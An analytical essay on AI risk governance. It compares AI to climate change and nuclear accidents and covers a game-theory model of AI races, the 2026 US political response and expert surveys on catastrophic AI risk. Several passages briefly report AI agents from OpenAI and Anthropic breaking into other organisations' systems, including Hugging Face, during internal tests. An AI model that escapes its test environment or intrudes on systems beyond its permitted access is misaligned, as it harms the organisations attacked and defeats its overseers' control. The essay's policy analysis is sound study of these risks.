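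The practical argument for a body that tests models itself is that it would depend less on what companies publish. A panel that reviews published work knows only what developers choose to publish, and the United Nations panel found that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy website, pointed out that the IPCC can rely mostly on public and academic research, whereas AI companies hold much of the data about their products' effects and employ most new AI PhDs. But most of the testing body's money would probably come from the industry, and developers would help design the first tests. Hassabis wants a board with a majority of independent members to offset this, but the body might still struggle to persuade people that it was impartial, as an IPCC funded by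 oil companies would have.

### Harm without a single event

Climate change is also the obvious example of severe harm that no single event causes, which is why Kasirzadeh used it to explain accumulative risk. Grey and Segerie add that when harm emerges from many systems at once, responsibility is spread too thinly for the usual ways of holding someone accountable to work. The UN panel worries about a gradual loss of reliable information, which could weaken public trust and democratic debate even though no single fabricated video does much damage.

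The comparison with climate change holds only if AI's effects persist and build up, as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere. Many AI harms don't build up this way. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to steal $1,000, the loss doesn't make the next theft any worse.

The comparison with climate change may fit best for AI models whose weights anyone can download. Released models accumulate and nobody can recall them, much like carbon dioxide emissions. However, a model may become less dangerous over time as companies fix the software flaws it can find, while carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet.

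Public trust could also decline over time, but it can recover, and nobody has measured how much AI has reduced it. The panel concedes that the evidence provides snapshots of AI's effects on individuals and societies, "but not the cumulative trajectory". The climate comparison explains how such harm could grow and gives a reason to look for it, but it can't establish that the harm is growing.

### The cost of waiting

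Hassabis mentioned climate change mainly as an example of delay. Governments took too long to coordinate a response, he said, and people are living with the consequences. Critics of the industry add that companies keep the profits from moving quickly while the public bears the risk. Grey and Segerie call this corporate indifference and list it among the factors that make every AI risk more likely and more severe.

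The history of climate change gives this charge some support. Exxon's own scientists accurately forecast global warming from the late 1970s, while the company stressed the uncertainty in public. The incentive can exist without any deception. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 per cent chance that the model causes $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the early release is a net loss for society. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its own expected loss is only $200 million, and the release looks profitable.

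Unlike Exxon's executives, several AI executives warn loudly about their own products. Chatonsky points out that Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction while leading the company that, in Chatonsky's view, pushes AI hardest. These warnings make it easier for governments to act, but they don't change the sums in the example.

The price of delay is much easier to calculate for the climate. People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C of warming. Another year at the present rate therefore adds

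0.45 °C × 40 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.02 °C.

No one can make this calculation for a year's delay in regulating AI, because the answer depends on whether a dangerous model appears during that year and whether the missing rule would have stopped it. Waiting can also help, because a later rule can draw on better evidence. In 2023 Hinton himself called a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems "utterly unrealistic", and wanted a lot of resources to go into working out what to do. The warning about delay therefore supports starting research and testing early more strongly than it supports any particular restriction.

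### How scientists link a heatwave to emissions

The calculation above is possible because climate scientists use a common physical quantity, tonnes of carbon dioxide, and can convert other gases into it. A tonne of methane warms the planet about as much as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, or about 80 tonnes over 20 years, so the conversion depends partly on the period chosen. Scientists also have thermometer records from 1850, air bubbles up to 800,000 years old in Antarctic ice, and models they can check against both.

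With these they can estimate how much emissions contributed to a particular heatwave. Researchers first define the event, for instance an average summer temperature above a certain level in one region. Using weather records and many runs of a climate model, they then compare how often it occurs with and without the greenhouse gases that people have added. Suppose the heat occurs in 50 of 1,000 simulated years with the added gases, and in 10 of 1,000 without them. Emissions have made it five times as likely, and

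share due to emissions = 1 − 10 ÷ 50 = 80 per cent.

Four in five heatwaves of this kind would not have happened without the emissions, although the method doesn't show which ones. In 2004 Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen published the first well-known result of this type, finding it very likely that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003.

The method depends on a believable simulation of the world without emissions, and no one has a comparable one of a society without AI. Investigators can sometimes work out what would otherwise have happened in a single incident, as with the break-in at Hugging Face, but for a whole country they have only partial substitutes for a simulation.

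The United Nations panel cites a controlled experiment in which an AI model designed to persuade shifted the attitudes of opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The experiment measured the effect of a conversation in a study, which is limited evidence about an election in which people hear many competing messages. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in 2024. Experts disagree about how far AI-enabled interference played a part in cases like this, and they can't rerun the election without AI to find out.

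Researchers can also compare groups of workers. One study that the panel cites found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. AI may do more harm to young workers under American institutions, or something other than AI may explain part of the American fall. Climate scientists can at least check conflicting results against the same laws of physics.

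AI also has no equivalent of the tonne of carbon dioxide. The closest candidate is the number of computing operations used to train a model, which Californian and European law both use to decide which models to cover. But this number doesn't measure the harm a model causes. A model for predicting the shapes of proteins and a model for breaking into computers could take the same number of operations to train and be dangerous in very different ways. Even AI's greenhouse gas emissions, which do have a unit, lack standardised reporting across a system's life, according to the panel.

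### Fewer producers and faster change

Almost everyone contributes to climate change, while few organisations can build a frontier model. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States and China accounted for 88 per cent of the total. An agreement between their governments could cover most of the leading AI developers, but an agreement between them on emissions could not solve climate change, because the two countries emit less than half of the world's carbon dioxide.

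The contrast depends partly on whether one counts producers or users. A 2017 analysis by CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental data, linked 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 fossil fuel producers by including emissions from the fuel their customers burned. AI also has a handful of producers and more than a billion users. Controls on developers would work well against a dangerous model that a company still keeps on its own computers, but much less well against a model that people have already downloaded, or against harm from the way employers and governments use ordinary products.

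AI also changes much faster than the climate. The planet warms by roughly a quarter of a degree in a decade, so an IPCC assessment remains a good guide for years. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be three to eight times as long by the next annual report. The panel's figures ran only to May 2026, and ten days after it published them, OpenAI's agents began their main intrusion into Hugging Face. Annual reports are too slow to warn governments about a new model's abilities, though they may be frequent enough to track effects on wages or public trust, which take years to appear.

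### Climate science before the consensus

Supporters of an AI panel can reasonably answer some of these contrasts by pointing out that climate scientists did not begin with a consensus either. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* describes how scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss a warming trend that human activity seemed partly to explain. The IPCC followed in 1988. In its first report, in 1990, it said that clear detection of the human effect in observations was probably at least a decade away. Governments still agreed a climate treaty in 1992, three years before the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence on global climate".

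Governments created a climate panel and a climate treaty before scientists could confidently attribute global warming to people, and long before anyone could do so for a single heatwave. So disagreement about AI is no reason to do without a scientific panel. The article suggests that a panel could usefully begin by agreeing on what nobody knows. The UN has also moved faster on AI than it did on climate change. The first report from its AI panel came about ten months after the resolution that created the panel.

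The reply is less convincing as a prediction that AI research will mature in the same way. By 1985 physicists had known for more than a century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and instruments in Hawaii had recorded its rise since 1958. They mainly disagreed about how much warming would follow, and when. AI researchers still disagree about whether some of the worst outcomes are possible at all, and their estimates of when AI will reach particular abilities can differ by decades or even centuries. More data helped climate scientists settle their dispute because they had already agreed on what to measure, and AI researchers would first have to reach that agreement.

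## Whether a disaster would bring regulation

The Chernobyl and climate comparisons suggest opposite answers. The executive in Stuart Russell's story expects a Chernobyl-scale disaster to make governments finally act. But governments have cut emissions slowly despite repeated climate disasters. A heatwave killed about 70,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2003. France had a heat warning system by the next summer, which was cheap and fixed the most obvious failure, but the deaths had no comparable effect on emissions.

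### When a disaster changes the law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events". These are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or could easily have done more, and they affect one area or group in particular. Officials and the public learn about them at almost the same time, so officials can't easily deal with the problem quietly, and people who have long wanted a new law can use the news to demand it.

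Many such events still change nothing. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a law becomes likely when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. A disaster can draw attention to the problem, but it doesn't provide a workable proposal, and it may not change who holds power. Kingdon thought disasters mostly strengthened concerns people already had.

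The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill met all these conditions. When the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and draft bills already existed. Television showed dead birds on the beaches, and everyone knew who owned the ship. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. Nobody died in the spill, so a disaster can lead to regulation without a high death toll.

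An AI-enabled attack that closed the banks for a week would be sudden and impossible to hide, though investigators might need months to work out what AI contributed. Thousands of small frauds would probably never become a focusing event. An incident that a company discovers first and reports weeks later, as happened with the Australian Medicare portal, probably wouldn't become one either.

### What Three Mile Island and Chernobyl changed

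The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led American nuclear companies to police themselves. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect every plant and then grades it. Chief executives learned one another's grades, so a badly run plant embarrassed its owner. The companies accepted this because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against the whole industry.

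AI developers have a similar shared interest. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) suggests that governments require the largest developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer could inspect its members and charge the riskier ones more. Trout doubts that developers would set this up unless forced to. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from such a rule.

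The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), often cited as a success, was backed by a government regulator. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The company replaced its leaders only after the shutdown.

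The effect of Three Mile Island is also easy to overstate. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after the accident, but orders had already collapsed because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 onwards, including those ordered well before the accident.

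After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two treaties within five months. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across its borders, and the other makes it easier to get help. The Soviet Union's silence had made the need obvious. The negotiators could also work from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants took until 1994. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and sets no penalties.

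Countries reacted very differently to the same nuclear accidents. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. France kept building reactors. Ukraine banned new ones in 1990 but lifted the ban three years later because it was short of electricity. Sweden decided after Three Mile Island to give up nuclear power by 2010, but it abandoned the plan and still has six reactors. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, 37 years after Chernobyl and 12 years after Fukushima. Austrians voted against opening a finished plant in November 1978, before any of these accidents.

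A strong reaction can also do harm. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, the economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang estimate that Chernobyl led countries, almost all of them democracies, to build 389 fewer nuclear plants than they otherwise would have. Power stations that burned fossil fuels filled much of the gap, and their pollution shortened people's lives. The economists put the loss at about 318 million years of life, or

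318 million ÷ 389 ≈ 820,000 years of life per missing plant.

For comparison, if each of the roughly 9,000 cancer deaths in the broader UN projection shortened a life by 40 years, the accident's radiation would have caused the loss of 360,000 years of life. That is less than half the estimated loss from not building one plant.

The estimate depends heavily on how many reactors countries would have built without Chernobyl, which nobody can observe. It is especially doubtful for the United States, where utilities had stopped ordering reactors years earlier. Even if the true figure is only a hundredth as large, the reaction to the accident still took more years of life than the radiation did. People who hope that an AI disaster will bring regulation therefore have reason to consider what kind. A ban that also stopped hospitals and security teams from using safe systems could cause deaths too.

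### Why a warning shot might not slow a race

Fear might not be enough to stop companies or countries that are racing each other. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) uses game theory to argue that a "warning shot", a disaster less severe than the worst case, would not slow a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the mental work people can).

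In the model, two rivals each decide whether to deploy such a system first. The one that does pays a cost. If the system is safe, it wins a prize, and in the simplest version the other side gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both sides suffer the same disaster. So

value of deploying first = chance of safety × prize − chance of disaster × harm − cost

value of letting the rival deploy = − chance of disaster × harm.

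The harm appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares them:

gain from deploying first = chance of safety × prize − cost.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side 20. Deploying first is worth 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, and letting the rival deploy is worth −10, so deploying first is better by 40. Now suppose a warning shot convinces both sides that a disaster would cost each of them 200. Deploying first is then worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and letting the rival deploy is worth −100, so deploying first is still better by 40. Each side would rush to deploy a system that it expected to leave it worse off, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

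Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Gain from deploying first if a disaster costs 20 | Gain if it costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Each side thinks its rival's system has only a 30% chance of being safe | 44 | 80 |
| A rival that feels less hurried would raise its chance of safety to 80% | 34 | −20 |
| If one side waits, nobody deploys | 30 | −60 |
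| The side that deploys must pay a further 100 if the system is unsafe | −10 | −10 |
| The loser receives 45% of the prize | −5 | −5 |

If both sides trust their own safety work more than their rival's, a warning shot makes the race worse. Tan attributes this attitude to several AI leaders, who have justified building advanced systems by arguing that someone less careful would otherwise build them first.

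If racing itself makes a system more dangerous, the harm no longer cancels out, and a warning shot can persuade a rival to wait. Tan assumes that safety improves with more research, but compares deploying and waiting at the same moment, which leaves out the safety a rival would gain from extra months of testing. A warning shot could also change people's view of how likely a disaster is, and that likelihood doesn't cancel out even in Tan's version. In the example, the gain from deploying first disappears once both sides think the system has less than a 10 per cent chance of being safe.

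The case where nobody deploys resembles a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back usually avoids war. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which restraint can last if the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. In the example, the warning shot creates this condition, because a side that broke a shared pause would gain 30 before it and lose 60 after it. Tan replies that the RAND model describes rivals who have not yet started, whereas in a race already under way each must assume the other will continue.

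The two models differ mainly on whether rivals can trust each other to stop. Inspections could help, and Tan expects them to calm the early part of a race. But the slower side might also learn from them that it was about to lose, and be tempted to deploy an unsafe system at the last minute.

The last two rows of the table show Tan's own remedies, which would work without making anyone more afraid because they change what the winner pays or how much it keeps. A developer might have to hand over a large sum before deployment and get it back only if independent experts certified the system as safe. To make private incentives match the interests of both sides, the sum would have to be twice the harm each would suffer. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum against global ruin, but thinks smaller sums would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

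The model's weakest assumption is that the winner takes almost everything. That may be true of a country that gains overwhelming military power, but it is much less true of today's AI companies, several of which sell similar products. Tan also accepts that a warning shot would work if it frightened governments into imposing liability or sharing the prize. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that competitors would stop by themselves, but it is compatible with the executive's hope that a disaster would make governments stop them.

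### What followed the incidents of 2026

The AI break-ins of summer 2026 did too little harm to show how governments would respond to a disaster. They do give some evidence of how governments respond to smaller warnings, if one separates what the break-ins caused from what was already under way.

The companies reacted fastest. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes pausing some of its training for two weeks in August and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses count against the simplest reading of Tan's model, but they were short, and OpenAI was also worried at the time about how well its next model could hack. OpenAI also bore more of the harm than its rivals, since it alone had to answer for what its agents did.

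In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that more executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals or other institutions to restrain everyone, as one would expect from Russell's prisoner's dilemma. The usual objection, found in Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), is that slowing American companies could give China an advantage. Both positions fit Tan's account fairly well.

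In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed a separate inquiry covering several AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which suggests that the disclosure did not prompt it.

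The incidents influenced the state laws even less. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and the Illinois law closely follows them. The incidents' influence on the AI Kill Switch Act is less certain. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the break-in. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so they had probably prepared it earlier and saw an opportunity, much as Kingdon would expect. The companies also already had their own plans for regulation, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes how the disclosures turned these "thought exercises" into an urgent political fight.

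Despite the urgency, Congress did not pass an AI law. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress, and President Trump still opposed regulation. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying.

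Instead, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the end of September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, relying mostly on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, and leaving room for later regulation. The incidents and that autumn's wider argument over how fast AI should develop probably both helped bring it about. Like INPO, the accord relies on an industry to police itself. But INPO was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, while nothing in the accord allows anyone to stop a company that ignores its auditors.

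### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* puts the share at 65 per cent among Democrats and 39 per cent among Republicans.

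The poll can't show how much the break-ins mattered, because it covered AI and data centres together. Many voters were angry about the effect of data centres on electricity bills. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, also mentions high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. Voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on data centres. Such measures could slow the construction of computing capacity, but they would not stop an AI agent from escaping a test.

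Democrats now have many proposals. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be illegal for a person. She is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable models, to require more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

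Trahan's liability bill is closest to what Tan recommends, since it would make the developer pay for harm that others suffer. But victims could sue only after they were harmed, and a bankrupt company could not pay them in full. This is why Tan wants the money set aside before deployment.

The votes for any of these bills are still uncertain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if they all agreed. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of both houses. With every member voting, that means

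290 − 259 = 31 House Republicans, and 67 − 56 = 11 Senate Republicans.

Some Republicans already support measures such as the Kill Switch Act and liability for developers. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, says that Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thinks a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Mills adds that Democrats could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. The journalist Shakeel Hashim is more optimistic, predicting that a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it.

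Newton's own example suggests that public alarm may not lead to regulation. After the 2016 election many Americans were alarmed about social media, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation, leaving most of the task to judges and juries. The alarm lasted for years without a majority forming behind one proposal. The same could happen with AI. In early December AP found no clear agreement on which ideas should become law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules, although 64 per cent of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

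Congress may also act on whichever problem is most recent. In November a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the chip maker's sales to China renewed interest in export controls, and members of both parties tried to add them to the annual defence bill. National Law Review considers such controls among the AI measures most likely to pass. They might slow a Chinese competitor, but they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from getting into Hugging Face.

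More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, Lau and colleagues report. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to ask its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies what happened, and to advise Congress. This could make Congress less likely to respond with a law that addresses the wrong problem, though the caucus would depend partly on information from the companies involved.

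Those companies are also preparing for the aftermath of a disaster. According to the October Axios report, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), executives believed regulation had no chance at the time. They were educating members of Congress because they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a first disaster.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios to be prepared, and Anthropic declined to comment. Such preparation is sensible, and legislators will need technical advice in a crisis. But if Kingdon is right that a disaster helps whoever already has a proposal, the companies' early work could give them a large influence over any regulation that follows.

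A Democratic aide told Axios that Washington can put party differences aside in a real crisis, as it did in 2008 and during Covid. But after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, Congress took less than three weeks to approve a $700 billion rescue for the financial system and 22 months to pass the main law changing how banks had to behave. After an AI disaster, money for repairs could similarly arrive long before any rules for developers, which would give the companies time to argue for their own drafts.

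## Why experts do not share one picture of severe AI harm

Legislators writing rules after an AI disaster would get conflicting answers from experts about what to guard against next. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts it at 99.99 per cent, and Elon Musk at around 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

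Experts who estimate the chance of "doom" may not be estimating the same thing. The word can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei for his estimate in September 2025, he gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That phrase could cover anything from mass unemployment to extinction. Surveys that define the outcome first are better evidence of how far experts disagree.

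### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

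For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. Someone who expected moderate harm might give 80 points to "substantial" and 20 to "severe". The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
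| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1m | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1m to $100m | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100m to $10bn | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100bn to $10tn or more | Global collapse of democracy |

If an outcome involved several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study.

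Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design; the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks; and competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44) came next. On average, experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, and gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance. The figures were lower when experts assumed that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, but none fell below 5 per cent.

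These percentages look less extreme given that the financial threshold is easier to reach than the one for deaths. Treating $100 billion in losses as equivalent to 1 million deaths implies $100,000 per life, compared with $20 million under the state laws. At the official American value of a life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,600 deaths, so a wave of fraud could count as catastrophic while doing a small fraction of the harm of a million deaths. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because Saeri and colleagues raised the top threshold after a pilot test without moving the one below it.

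MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that most risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. But those frameworks usually deal with dams and similar structures, for which engineers have records of failures. Saeri and colleagues say their percentages summarize what experts believe, which may not match how often such events happen.

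### How far apart the experts were

Averages hide most of the disagreement. For dangerous capabilities, the published 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, but this describes the uncertainty in the average. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of that risk rated it, the interval implies that the spread of individual answers was roughly

standard deviation ≈ (26.4 − 16.9) ÷ (2 × 1.96) × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points.

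The spread in the points experts gave catastrophe is larger than the average. Since nobody could give fewer than zero points, many experts must have given catastrophe only a few while a minority gave it many. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts disagreed sharply about catastrophe, although typical scores for overall severity clustered around "substantial".

The experts also disagreed about priorities. Each could name up to three of 24 risks as top concerns. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5 per cent.

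Some of the written comments suggest that experts were measuring different things. One expert put the threshold for catastrophic losses at $20 billion, when it was actually $100 billion. Another, writing about AI's effect on shared beliefs, cited the costs of the war in Ukraine and deaths from Covid, most of which would have happened without AI. A third asked whether to count all the harm in which AI played a part or only the harm that AI added, which the survey left each expert to decide.

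The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably take the subject seriously, and they rated only their own specialities. This is a bigger problem for the averages than for the evidence of disagreement, because a more varied panel would probably have disagreed more.

### Experts against superforecasters

An earlier project tried to bring opposing views closer together. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament for experts on existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people, which is 800 times the number of deaths in the Delphi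 study's top level. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, discussion and cash prizes were supposed to make the two groups converge, but their views remained apart.

The institute then recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a concerned group of experts and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, looked for the sources of their disagreement. The table gives each group's median estimate.

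| Outcome | More worried group | Less worried group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 (tournament) | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| AI kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 (tournament) | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |
| AI causes human extinction, by 2100 (tournament) | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, by 2100 (later study) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, within 1,000 years (later study) | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

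The ratio of 167 overstates the disagreement among experts generally, because the institute chose people with opposing views. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the sceptics were nearly as pessimistic as the concerned group when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, highlights this as one of the most thought-provoking results.

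Two things changed at once between the last two rows, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. If the sceptics' 30 per cent were spread evenly over ten centuries, the risk in each would be

1 − 0.7^(1/10) ≈ 3.5 per cent,

or about 29 times the 0.12 per cent they gave for existential catastrophe by 2100. They must therefore expect much of the danger to come later, or to take forms less final than extinction. Either belief matters for policy. Someone who expects trouble in the year 2600 can agree that AI is dangerous and still see no need for emergency laws now.

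Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. According to a summary of Vox's report on the study, republished by Ethical Psychology, the disagreement did not come from different information or too little contact with opposing views, because the participants had plenty of information and plenty of contact with those views.

### No past case to learn from

Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so nobody can calculate how often one happens. A simple formula illustrates how much freedom this leaves. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened:

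chance of a first disaster next year = 1 ÷ (years without one + 2).

If we count from 1956, when AI research got its name, there have been 70 years without a catastrophe, and the formula gives 1 ÷ 72, or 1.4 per cent. If we count only the roughly two years in which companies have widely used capable autonomous agents, it gives 1 ÷ 4, or 25 per cent. Neither figure is a serious forecast, and they differ only because we started counting from different dates.

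The surveys support this explanation. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks that have no historical record, such as AI systems with goals that conflict with ours, than about risks such as cybercrime. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups agreed much more about nuclear war, for which they could at least draw on two bombings and several near misses.

But missing data should make people uncertain, and many of them aren't. A forecaster who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent is almost sure that it won't happen. The lack of cases also doesn't explain why superforecasters gave lower figures than experts, since neither group had any cases to go on. The two groups must have started with different expectations.

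### What people think AI resembles

Experts' expectations of severe AI harm depend partly on their reference class, the group of past cases they treat as similar to AI. A forecaster who groups AI with nuclear weapons may think a single failure could be irreversible, while one who groups it with steam engines and electricity may expect painful changes that institutions eventually manage.

The best-known case for the second view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

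They distinguish inventing a new AI method from developing products and from getting people to adopt them. Invention can be fast while product development and adoption remain slow. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

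Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. After failures like that, hospitals and regulators demand better evidence, which gives everyone time to notice mistakes.

This argument is strong for hospitals and factories but much weaker for harm done by people who don't care about safety, because criminals don't need a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that risks arise mainly from deploying AI, and less from developing it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had adopted them. Hugging Face did contain the damage, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that societies should prepare for catastrophic risks mainly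 by becoming more resilient.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It presents biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. If so, AI is more capable than they expected, but that doesn't refute their separate claim that adoption will be slow.

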